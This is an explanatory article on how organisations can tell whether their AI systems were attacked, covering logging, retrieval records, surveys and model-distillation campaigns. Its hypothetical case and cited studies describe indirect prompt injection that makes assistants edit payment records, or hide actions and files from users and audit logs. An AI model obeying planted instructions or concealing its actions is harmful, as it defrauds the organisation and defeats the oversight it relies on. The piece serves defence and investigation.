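# Knowing whether an AI system was attacked: logging, detection, investigation and tests of incident response

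## What does it take to know whether an AI system was attacked?

Attack monitoring for AI systems is the branch of computer security concerned with finding out whether someone has manipulated, corrupted or copied a working AI system, or tried to. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. Companies now connect these models to their files, mailboxes and databases. A connected model can follow instructions that a stranger has put in a document, so an attacker may not need to steal a password or exploit a software flaw. Security tools that detect stolen passwords and malicious code can miss such an attack, so the organisation has to rely on records of what the model read and did.

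### An example: the changed bank account

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturing company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can search the company's shared document store, send email and edit the supplier records that the finance department uses to make payments. Someone outside the company sends in a file that looks like a supplier's new delivery terms, and an employee saves it in the store. The file contains instructions near the end, in white type on a white page, for any AI system reading it to replace the supplier's bank account number with a different one and leave the change out of its reply. Some days later, an accounts clerk asks the assistant to summarise the supplier's terms. The assistant finds the file, changes the account number and returns an accurate summary of the delivery terms. Five weeks later, the company pays a large invoice. When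 the supplier writes to ask where the money is, the company finds the wrong account number in its database and starts its investigation from there.

Each step passed through a component that could have kept a record. The clerk's question went to the model endpoint, the interface applications use to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. The retrieval layer searched the document store and added passages from the file to the model's input, next to the clerk's question. The model then produced a tool call, a request to run an operation outside the model. This call was to enter the new account number in a supplier record, and ordinary software made the edit.

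Telemetry means the records a running system produces about its own activity, such as logs and alerts. A trace links the records from one request, so that an investigator can follow the clerk's question to the file and then to the edit. Without traces, the company might have separate logs of questions, searches and database changes, and still be unable to tell which question led to which change. The database log alone would show an edit by an account with permission to make it.

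### Attacks that work through the model

An AI-specific attack works through the model itself or the data it reads. Most of the definitions below come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's classification of these attacks (NIST, 2025).

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the system operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts the text in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads later, and the user is often the victim. NIST attributes the weakness to language models taking in data and instructions through one channel, so a supplier's file and a clerk's question, for example, reach the model as a single stretch of text. Attackers can hide the instruction in parts of a file that people do not see,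 encode it, or use a short first instruction that sends the model to another page for the rest.

Document poisoning means planting or altering material in the store that the retrieval layer searches, so that certain questions get answers the attacker chose. The planted text does not have to contain an instruction. A false account number for the supplier could be enough if the model repeats it to someone about to pay. Memory poisoning does the same to the notes that some assistants keep between conversations, so text from one session can affect many later ones. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides prompt-based attacks into seven stages and puts both kinds of poisoning under persistence, the stage where an attacker secures a lasting foothold. The categories overlap, and the supplier's file is an example of both document poisoning and indirect injection.

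Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or changes examples in the data developers use to build the model. For instance, the attacker may buy lapsed or unguarded web addresses listed in a dataset and replace their content. The model may then behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears in its input. A company that buys the finished model has no log of these changes to the data.

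In model extraction, an attacker sends a model specially made queries and uses the answers to work out its design or internal parameters, and so copy part of it. The queries arrive at the endpoint like any others and do not change records or trigger payments. The loss is that the attacker now also has knowledge of how the model is built.

### From attempt to harm

People use the word "attack" for at least five different events, and proof of one is often poor proof of the next.

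| Event | In the supplier case | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Someone writes the instruction and gets the file into the store | The file, with its origin and date |
| Delivery | The retrieval layer puts the passage in the model's input | A copy of the exact text the model received |
| Influence | The passage changes what the model produces | Output that nothing else in the input explains, or reruns with and without the passage |
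| Action | The assistant edits the account number | The tool call with its contents, and the database's change history |
| Harm | The money goes to the wrong account | Bank and accounting records, outside the AI system |

Harm alone doesn't prove that an AI system was attacked, any more than an attempted attack proves that harm followed. The same wrong account number could have come from a clerk who believed a fraudulent email, without the assistant being involved.

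Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory is about attempted attacks. Threat researchers at Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known patterns of prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, they used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. They found pranks, search-engine optimisation, helpful guidance for AI agents, text meant to keep agents away, and some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A search for known patterns will miss new ones, and it cannot show whether any model read the pages or obeyed the instructions in them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and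 Acharya, 2026) is a large study of the same problem, undertaken because the real-world impact of such text remained unclear.

Laboratory tests can follow an attack further, and in these tests agents often engaged with malicious content without completing the attacker's goal. *ANGLER* (2026) tested agents that browse the web and measured how often they engaged with planted content and how often the attacker had reached the goal by the end of the task. With planted pop-ups, the figures were 52.4% and 17.1%; with distracting content, they were 47.0% and 17.8%. An organisation that counted every click on malicious content as a successful attack would therefore overestimate successful attacks about threefold. If it counted only completed attacks, it would miss most of the cases in which an attacker had steered its agent.

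The same tests show that a model's resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence that it will resist another. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, engaged with 83.3% of the pop-ups. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate was at most 2.3% for each of the four kinds of planted web content, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was at most 5.4%. But direct prompt injection reached its goal about a third of the time against each newer model.

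### Four explanations of a quiet log

Suppose the company's security team had checked its alerts a week before the payment and found none. The lack of alerts would not have shown which of four things had happened. There might have been no attack. A control might have blocked an attack without raising an alert, as a mail filter does when it discards a file. An attack might have reached the model and failed for a reason unrelated to any control. Or an attack might have succeeded undetected, which is what happened here.

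Researchers who test a defence have to distinguish attacks it blocked from attacks that would have failed anyway, and the good ones measure both. *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for web agents, reports how often attacks compromised the agent and, separately, how often the defence actively neutralised them. Across its main tests, the defence cut attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%. On WASP, a public set of injection tests, only one of 21 plain attacks succeeded in one setting and none of 21 in the other, even with the defence switched off. A company that had installed the defence first and then saw all 42 attacks fail might have credited it with 42 blocks, although 41 of those attacks failed without it too.

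*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that an undefended agent may appear to resist an injection only because carrying it out takes too much work. In some WASP tests, the agent sees the injected text only after clicking a link. The paper's revised tests add a much easier goal, which the agent can fulfil with a single click on a highlighted link. In the supplier case, the edit might have failed because the form required a tax number that the attacker had left out. The attacker could then have succeeded by sending a second file that included the number.

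*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that provides the largest body of evidence on attacks that succeed without anyone noticing. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted only if software confirmed from the tool calls that the agent had performed the harmful action and a second judge found that the agent's final reply concealed it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and text in a fake marketing message makes the agent mark an important deadline notice as read and omit it from the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary, much like the accounts clerk's.

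Competitors could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. Real attackers seldom have these advantages, so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Two other findings apply better to ordinary use. Successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so a run of failures was no sign that later attempts would fail too. Attacks could also go unnoticed even when they were logged. Most agent interfaces keep a history of tool calls, but the histories are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively in practice.

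A month without alerts is more reassuring if the company's detectors would have flagged a larger share of real attacks. Working out how reassuring it is requires a measurement of that share, and few organisations can do this.

### What surveys can and cannot count

Surveys ask organisations whether they were attacked, but a log that shows no sign of an attack doesn't settle that question. A respondent who answers "no breach" may be in any of the four situations.

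IBM publishes the best-known series, using data collected by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. In IBM (2025), 13% of organisations reported breaches of AI models or applications, and a further 8% did not know whether they had suffered one. IBM (2026) put the share reporting such a breach at more than 20%; the law firm Alston & Bird gives it as 21%. Both studies covered only organisations that had suffered a data breach of some kind, 600 in the first and 602 in the second, so the share among all organisations could be a good deal lower.

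The rise from 13% to 21% also doesn't measure a rise in attacks on AI, because more companies were running AI systems by then and more may have been looking for attacks. Slow detection adds further error. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the organisations in the later study took 183 days on average to identify a breach, so a company could truthfully answer "no" while an intruder was already in its systems.

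The definition is also loose. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes an AI-related breach as an attack on AI models or applications. That includes prompt injection, which was among the costliest types at an average of $5.89 million. But the most common causes in the 2026 study were compromised plug-ins, applications and programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), so many of these breaches were ordinary intrusions into AI systems.

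Other vendors report rates four times as high. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 89.5% of organisations had suffered a breach related to generative AI in the past year and 88.4% a breach related to AI agents. These rates are high in large part because the survey counted incidents such as an assistant generating inaccurate or otherwise untrustworthy content (reported by 40.1% of organisations), a coding assistant writing insecure code (33.6%) and the discovery of staff using unapproved assistants (20.4%). Only 4.1% reported that an unauthorised party had gained access to their generative AI tools.

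Different definitions do not explain the whole gap between the two surveys, since 39.6% of AvePoint's respondents reported a prompt injection that got past an assistant's guardrails, nearly twice IBM's rate for all AI breaches together. Some of the remaining gap may arise because AvePoint could count a model that followed a planted instruction and did no damage, while IBM asks about breaches. The samples also differ. *The State of AI 2026* (2026), Osterman Research's page on the AvePoint survey, says that AvePoint commissioned the survey of 750 leaders responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. AvePoint sells software for governing AI agents.

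The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) provides a rough check on AvePoint's 89.5% figure. It asked about every kind of cyber attack and breach, and Computer Weekly reports that 43% of businesses and 69% of large firms had experienced one in the past year. The two surveys had different respondents, but it would be odd if breaches of AI systems alone were so much more common than breaches of every kind. AvePoint's figure therefore probably doesn't measure breaches in the usual sense of the word.

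Cisco (2025) reports a similar result. Of 8,000 business leaders with security responsibilities, 86% had seen at least one AI-related incident in the past 12 months. In the full index, however, only 49% had experienced any cyberattack in the past year. Either the respondents did not consider many of the AI incidents to be attacks, or they answered inconsistently. The 86% figure also combines attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection (35%) and data poisoning (38%), with AI-enhanced social engineering (42%), which uses AI to deceive people and whose target may not own an AI system.

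Attacks using AI are easy to confuse with attacks on AI systems when a survey reports how many organisations don't know whether they were attacked. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, found that 35% of European organisations could not say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them. The figure comes from 681 individual professionals who answered in February 2026, and it covers attacks using AI, such as convincing machine-written phishing emails. It doesn't measure how many organisations could tell whether someone had manipulated their own assistant. IBM reports attacks using AI separately from attacks on AI systems, and its 2026 study found that they made up one in four malicious breaches.

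HiddenLayer (2026) gives a closer answer. It surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 31% did not know whether they had experienced an AI security breach in the past year. HiddenLayer sells tools for detecting such breaches, so it has an interest in the result. Still, its 31% and IBM's 8% may both be accurate, because IBM's organisations had all recently found and investigated a breach, and people who have just done that know more about their systems than most. HiddenLayer also found that 53% had withheld a breach report for fear of backlash, so even organisations that know about a breach may not say so in a survey.

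### Why organisations lack the records

The surveys show that many organisations cannot tell whether their AI systems were attacked. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives some of the reasons. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks, taken from notes and kept anonymous, by type of monitoring and type of difficulty, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This method can show which problems practitioners raise, but not how common those problems are. The workshops also predate the agents that companies run today.

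Fragmented logging is one of those problems. When the parts of a system run on separate machines and services, their logs are difficult to collect in one place, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. With the manufacturer's assistant, for example, the model provider may hold the record of the clerk's question, the document store a record of the search, and the finance database a record of the edit, each with its own clock and its own rules on how long to keep data.

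Limited visibility makes it harder to piece together evidence of an attack. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information about a system in use. Workshop participants said they could not see what outside applications did with their data, or which AI services employees used through personal accounts. Privacy law and promises to customers can stop one company from sharing its activity logs with another. In Cisco's survey, 60% of respondents said their IT teams could not see the specific requests employees made to generative AI tools.

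Expertise is also scarce. The report quotes a finding that, when security teams lack the relevant expertise, "organizations may lack the capability to identify and disclose AI attacks". Only 7.1% of AvePoint's respondents said that poor logging had hindered an investigation into an AI agent. This is weak evidence that logs are adequate, because a company usually discovers that its logs are inadequate when it tries to investigate something, and a company that never noticed an attack has had no reason to try. One workshop participant asked of AI systems in general, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" The manufacturer can backtrack only if someone kept the text that the model received on the day of the edit, five weeks before the supplier's letter arrived.

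## What do records of the model's inputs and outputs show?

Everything the manufacturer's assistant read on the day of the edit, and everything the model produced, passed through the model's endpoint. A log kept there can record the clerk's question, the planted instruction and the tool call together. The large cloud services leave these logs off by default. Some customers have good reasons to keep them off, since the logs would also collect their own customers' names, staff complaints and bank details.

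### Fields in an endpoint record

An endpoint record is the log entry for a single call to a model. In the fields below, the system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the application sends with every request. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write, and most providers charge by the token.

| Field | Question it answers | In the supplier case |
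|---|---|---|
| Caller | Which account or program sent the request? | The assistant's own account, probably not the clerk's |
| Time and request number | When did the call happen, and which other records belong with it? | The call came seconds before the database edit |
| Model name and version | Which model answered? | The model to use in any later rerun |
| System prompt | What had the developer told the model to do? | No standing order to change account numbers |
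| Full input | What text did the model receive? | The clerk's question and the passage with the instruction |
| Full output | What did the model produce? | The tool call, then the summary |
| Token counts | How much text went in and out? | Nothing unusual |
| Safety-classifier score | Did an automatic check find the text suspicious? | A high score only if the classifier recognised the instruction |

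The caller field often identifies a program rather than a person. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the logging guide for Amazon's Bedrock model service, describes a record that automatically includes the cloud identity behind each request. When one assistant serves a whole company, that identity usually belongs to the assistant, so it is the same for every employee's requests. A developer can tag each request with the employee's name or department, but the tag is the only field in the record that AWS does not fill in itself.

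The model name in a log can also be misleading, because the model an application asked for may not be the one that answered. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, has a separate field for each. To repeat a call, an investigator needs the name of the model that answered and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Neither OpenTelemetry's field list for model calls nor AWS's log format has a separate field for a safety score, so a company that runs its own classifier may have to store the scores elsewhere and match them to calls by request number.

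### The clerk's request in the log

The clerk's single question would have produced two records. In the first, the input is the system prompt, the question and the passages from the supplier's file, and the output is the tool call that changes the account number. The application then makes the change and calls the model again with the database's confirmation added to the input. In the second record, the output is the summary of the delivery terms.

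If the log records everything except the text of the inputs and outputs, an analyst sees two calls from the assistant's account a few seconds apart. The calls used the usual model, took in a few thousand tokens, returned a few hundred, and finished without errors. There might be hundreds of similar pairs on a working day.

When the log includes the text, the analyst can read the instruction. The white type that hid it from the employee doesn't hide it in the log, because software that extracts text from a file normally drops the colour. But the instruction is a few lines among several pages, and much of it looks like ordinary business writing. Suppliers that change banks do write to ask their customers to replace the old account number with a new one. The only part most readers would find odd is the request to keep quiet about the change.

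The log also doesn't reliably show which sentences came from someone entitled to give the assistant orders. OpenTelemetry's format labels each message with a role, such as user, assistant or tool, so a passage that arrived as a tool result is labeled "tool". But the manufacturer's application puts the passages in the same message as the clerk's question, so the attacker's sentence would be labeled "user" in its log, as if the clerk had typed it.

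The best clue in these records is the mismatch between the clerk's request for a summary and the model's response, which was a change to a payment record. An analyst who compared the two would have had a reason to look further, although many innocent requests also lead to actions that the user did not explicitly ask for.

The same records become much more useful once the supplier's letter arrives, because investigators can then search for the wrong account number. If the number first appears in a passage from the supplier's file and next in the tool call, they have shown that the passage reached the model and have good evidence that it influenced the call. If the records didn't include the text, investigators could still show that the assistant called the model just before the edit, but not what the model had read.

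### What cloud services record by default

None of these tools saves prompts by default. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of logging software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user turns this on. It considers the text sensitive and often large, and cites storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons for care. AWS keeps no invocation log until the customer enables it, and Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* states that request logging is off until the customer configures it. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs* covers a gateway in Azure that sits between a company's applications and their models. An administrator must enable a log of token counts and model names, then choose a further setting to include the messages.

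Switching the text on does not guarantee a complete record, as the last column shows.

| Tool | Without any change to settings | With text logging on | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Model name, token counts and errors | Instructions, inputs and outputs | Text that a filter or length limit removes |
| AWS | No invocation log | Full input and output with caller, time and model | Calls through some other endpoints; images, unless the customer selects them |
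| Google Cloud | No request log | Full request and response with time and model | Requests outside the chosen sample; pairs over 10 MB; calls to Claude models through global or multi-region endpoints |
| Microsoft | No log of model calls from the gateway | Prompts and answers, up to 2 MB each | Accurate token counts after a broken connection |

Google's sampling option lets a customer save money by logging only some requests, say a tenth. If the service picks them at random and keeps a share *s*, the chance that the log holds at least one of an attacker's *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. When the service logs a tenth of requests and the attacker makes 50, the chance is 99.5%. The attack using the supplier's file changed the account number with a single call, so the chance that the log would include it is 10%. A sampled log is adequate for billing and for attacks with many similar requests,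 but it will usually miss an attack that succeeds on the first request.

Gaps in endpoint coverage are harder to notice. If a developer moves the assistant to an AWS endpoint that the invocation log does not cover, logging stays on but new entries stop arriving, so the log looks as if nobody is using the assistant. A simple test of telemetry coverage (the share of security-relevant activity that the records capture in enough detail to check) is to compare the total tokens in the log with the tokens on the bill. If the log's total is much lower, calls are going somewhere the log does not cover.

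Attackers might use the size limits to keep requests out of the logs. For example, someone who controls a file could fill it with large images until the request passes 10 MB and Google's log skips it. This would work only against an application that sends whole files to the model. The manufacturer's assistant sends passages, so its requests stay small.

For production systems that handle sensitive data or produce a lot of telemetry, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the text of inputs and outputs separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then use the traces every day without reading anyone's prompts, and a smaller group can open the text during an investigation. But OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in development and do not yet include a common way to record those references.

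### What the provider sees and what the customer sees

Because a model provider handles requests from many companies, it might be able to find the same sentence in forty customers' inputs if the attacker had sent the same file to forty manufacturers. Each manufacturer could see only its own copy. But the provider would not know that the account number was wrong, because it has no supplier list, contract or old invoice to compare it with, and updating bank details is a normal task for a finance assistant. The manufacturer has those documents and could have checked the change with one phone call.

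When a company uses a model through a cloud service, the model's maker may also receive a log of the prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud, some model makers, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, require a tamper-proof log for certain advanced models so that their safety staff can look for abuse. Once the customer consents to a set of terms, Google shares this log with Anthropic in real time, even if the customer has not turned on its own request log. A company could therefore be sending every prompt to Anthropic while keeping no record itself, and after an incident it would have to ask another company what its assistant had read.

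Many models write out reasoning before they answer. That reasoning might mention the instruction in the supplier's file, but the customer may never receive it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that Gemini models typically give users only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes protected reasoning as a model's internal record for working through a task, which can contain information withheld from the final answer. Even with every logging option on, a customer would have only the summary or nothing, and so would any outside investigator who relied on the customer's files.

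Providers hide a model's reasoning partly to prevent model extraction, in which rivals use the text to copy the model. Hiding it also deprives customers of evidence that could help them investigate prompt injection. It is unclear how much evidence they lose, because a model may follow an injected instruction without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Copying a model with harmless-looking requests

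Distillation was the form of model extraction that companies reported most in 2026. It means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when a competitor does it without permission, usually through accounts that hide the competitor's identity.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives an example of a prompt used in such attacks, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. The manufacturer's finance department could have sent the same request. Anthropic considered it part of an attack because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, a pattern that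 no single record in the log would show.

Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. MiniMax had over 13 million, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The average is just under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without breaking any rule, so a limit on each account's use would have been a poor detector. Anthropic looked for signs that accounts belonged together:

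- In the DeepSeek campaign, the accounts had synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods.
- Prompts across a campaign were highly repetitive and concentrated on abilities that are valuable for training, such as coding and the use of tools.
- When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The attackers tried to break up these patterns. Moonshot used several kinds of account and more than one route to the model. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

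Google's main case from the same month was smaller. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. One instruction told the model to keep the language of its thinking consistent with the language of the user's input, which sounds like a request from someone who wants to follow the reasoning in their own language. Google took the range of questions as a sign that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and lowered the risk. It did not name the attackers, but described those behind such attempts in general as researchers and private companies around the world.

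By September the reported numbers were much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers seven campaigns that Anthropic had detected since February. Anthropic linked the largest campaign, which involved 151 million exchanges between May and July, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* adds that this traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If all those accounts were active on the peak day, each sent about 850 requests, or one every 100 seconds for 24 hours. That rate is much easier to notice than the rates in the February cases, although an automated coding agent can produce similar traffic. Better detection may explain part of the increase in reported exchanges.

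Some of the copying left even less evidence in the provider's logs. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude and trained on the responses. These prompts look like ordinary use because ordinary people wrote them. Other companies bought transcripts from resellers who had secretly saved their customers' conversations. The provider's log then contains only the original customers' requests, because the copying happens later, outside any system the provider can monitor.

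Customers can occasionally see this kind of attack in their own records. Resellers also use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. If they used one of the manufacturer's keys, the manufacturer could detect it without the text of any prompt. Its log would show calls at odd hours and token counts far above normal, and it would notice the charges.

In a joint advisory (2026), the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI list warning signs for providers to look for, including new accounts that go straight to maximum use, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and volumes typical of a large enterprise. The agencies also recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their data, because attackers spread requests across all of them and some resellers automatically obscure information about the user.

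The advisory also recommends subtly altering responses when a provider suspects copying. Honest customers suspected by mistake would receive worse answers, and their own logs would contain the altered text with no sign of why it had changed.

### Who was behind the accounts

Showing that accounts are working together is easier than showing who runs them. Anthropic said in February that it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details in the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

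These are reasonable kinds of evidence, but outsiders cannot test the conclusions without the underlying logs, which contain other customers' data. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and in the same post it argued that the attacks strengthen the case for US controls on chip exports, which it supports. The government advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, including all three companies Anthropic named in February. It is unclear how independent that agreement is, since the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own records.

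OpenAI's disclosure at the end of September is weaker on this point. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company linked parts of a campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. OpenAI was more specific about the method, saying that the operators obtained the model's protected reasoning by manipulating interactions with it, not by breaking the company's encryption or getting into stored conversations.

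Endpoint records can show that someone collected millions of answers. But even if the provider correctly attributes the collection to a company, the records don't show whether that company trained a model on the answers. Direct evidence of training would be on the company's own computers, so the provider has to infer whether training took place from things like release dates and the new model's behaviour.

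### Privacy and the life of a log

The text that would help the manufacturer's investigators is also a privacy risk. Employees paste customer complaints, medical notes and salary lists into assistants, and a full log collects them where a thief or a curious colleague could read them all. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded inputs and outputs are likely to contain personal information. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data only as long as necessary for their purpose. Network security counts as a legitimate purpose if the processing is necessary and proportionate, so a company may keep prompts to investigate attacks but must be able to justify how long it keeps them.

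The supplier investigation would have failed if the company had deleted prompts after 30 days, because the letter arrived more than five weeks after the edit. To limit the privacy risk of longer retention, the manufacturer could delete most prompts early and keep only the text of requests that led to a change in payment details. This requires a link between the model's records and the finance system, and it fails if the attacker targets something the company did not think to protect.

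Masking personal data is another common compromise, but software that blanks out bank account numbers before storage would delete the most important evidence here, the number that investigators need to find. A company could instead use a secret key to convert each number into a code. The same number would always produce the same code, so investigators could still find every record in which it appeared.

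Some customers go further and sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider agrees not to keep their prompts and responses after answering. This leaves fewer places from which the text can leak, but the provider cannot later search other customers' traffic for the planted sentence, and the customer's own log becomes the only copy. If that log is off, there is no record of what the model read. A customer that buys through a cloud service also has to check every party's terms, because the cloud company and the model maker may each handle the text.

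The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

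The manufacturer's assistant probably falls outside both groups, since summarising documents and editing supplier records are not among the listed uses. The Act does not generally require covered systems to keep a copy of every prompt. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, so many other systems might comply with logs that omit the text an investigator would want. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for an investigation, because organisations in IBM's 2026 study took about that long on average to identify a breach. A company that deleted its logs as soon as the Act allowed would have lost the earliest records in any case that took longer.

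## What do records of retrieved documents and stored memory show?

A full endpoint log would give the manufacturer the text of the planted instruction, but it might not show which file the text came from, who saved that file, or why the search selected it from thousands. Those facts have to come from the retrieval layer's own records, if it keeps any. When text logging is off at the endpoint, these records are also the best remaining evidence of what the model read.

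### How a passage reaches the model

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores each embedding in an index with a pointer to its document.

When the clerk asks about the supplier's terms, the assistant writes a search query, which may differ from the clerk's own words. The embedding model converts the query into numbers too, and the system compares it with the stored passages. A common measure is cosine similarity:

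sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

Here *q* and *p* are the embeddings of the query and the passage, and a score close to 1 means they are about much the same thing. The system ranks the passages by score, leaves out any the user isn't allowed to read, and keeps the top few. Some systems first use a second model to reorder the best matches. The application then joins the system prompt, the question and the chosen passages into a single input.

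To learn later what the model read, an investigator needs a record from each of these steps.

| Record | Question it answers | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | What did the assistant look for? | Delivery terms, nothing about bank accounts |
| Document identifier | Which file did the passage come from? | The file the employee saved |
| Exact passage | What text went into the input? | The last lines of the file, with the instruction |
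| Version or hash | Is the file still the same? | Only if nobody has replaced it |
| Rank and score | Why did the system choose this passage? | A close match with the supplier's name and terms |
| Access rights at the time | Could this user open the file, and who could change it? | The clerk could read it, and so could most of the staff |
| Index version | Which passages and embeddings did the search use? | The index as it stood on the day of the edit |

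A retrieved passage's similarity score can be a clue that it was planted. *CleanBase* (2026), which presents a method for finding malicious documents in a store, points out that some systems use a publicly available embedding model and disclose how they measure similarity. An attacker can then work out in advance how well a planted passage will match a likely question. A passage that scores far above all others for one question is therefore worth checking, although a well-written answer to that question would also score highly.

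### Why a file's name is not enough

Suppose the retrieval log contains only the name of the supplier's file. If the system had split the file into twelve passages and returned four, investigators could not tell from the name whether those four included the instruction. The model might have read only the delivery terms, in which case something else caused the edit.

The file may also have changed. A week after the edit, the attacker could send a "corrected" version without the instruction, and the employee would probably save it over the first one. Investigators who opened the file after the supplier's letter arrived would find ordinary delivery terms and might blame the assistant for a random error. If someone had deleted the file by then, the investigators would have only its name.

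Rebuilding the index can change what the clerk's query returns, even when every file is intact. Companies rebuild an index when they change the embedding model or the length of the passages. Passage 11 in the old index may then be part of passage 6 in the new one. Investigators who repeated the search would be testing the new index, which the clerk never used.

A hash, a short code calculated from a piece of text, solves part of this problem. In practice, any change to the text produces a different code. Hashes take up little space and put no readable names or account numbers in the log. But nobody can recover the text from a hash, so it helps only if the company also keeps old versions of its documents and can search them for a match. If the manufacturer deletes most prompts early, it could keep hashes of the retrieved passages instead.

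Even an exact copy of the passage shows only what the model received, and investigators need other methods to establish that the passage caused the edit.

The audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and chats, lists the resources Copilot accessed for each request. According to Microsoft, an entry can include the resource's identifier, name, web address and sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed it, and whether Microsoft's software detected an injected instruction in it. The common fields do not include the passage, the document's version or a hash. The user's prompt and Copilot's response appear only as ID numbers, but a separate Microsoft tool can display their text if the customer has enabled the right policies and permissions.

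An investigator with only the audit log would have to match the time of the request against the document store's version history to guess which text Copilot had read.

### The Copilot audit-log gap

For a time, Copilot's audit log could omit even the name of a file that Copilot had summarised. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed the problem in July 2025 while testing a product that relies on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes what he found. Normally, when he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit record listed the file. When he also asked it to leave out the link to the file, Copilot still returned the summary, but the record listed no file.

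An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without leaving the usual evidence. Korman first ran into the problem by accident, so it could also affect people who had nothing to hide.

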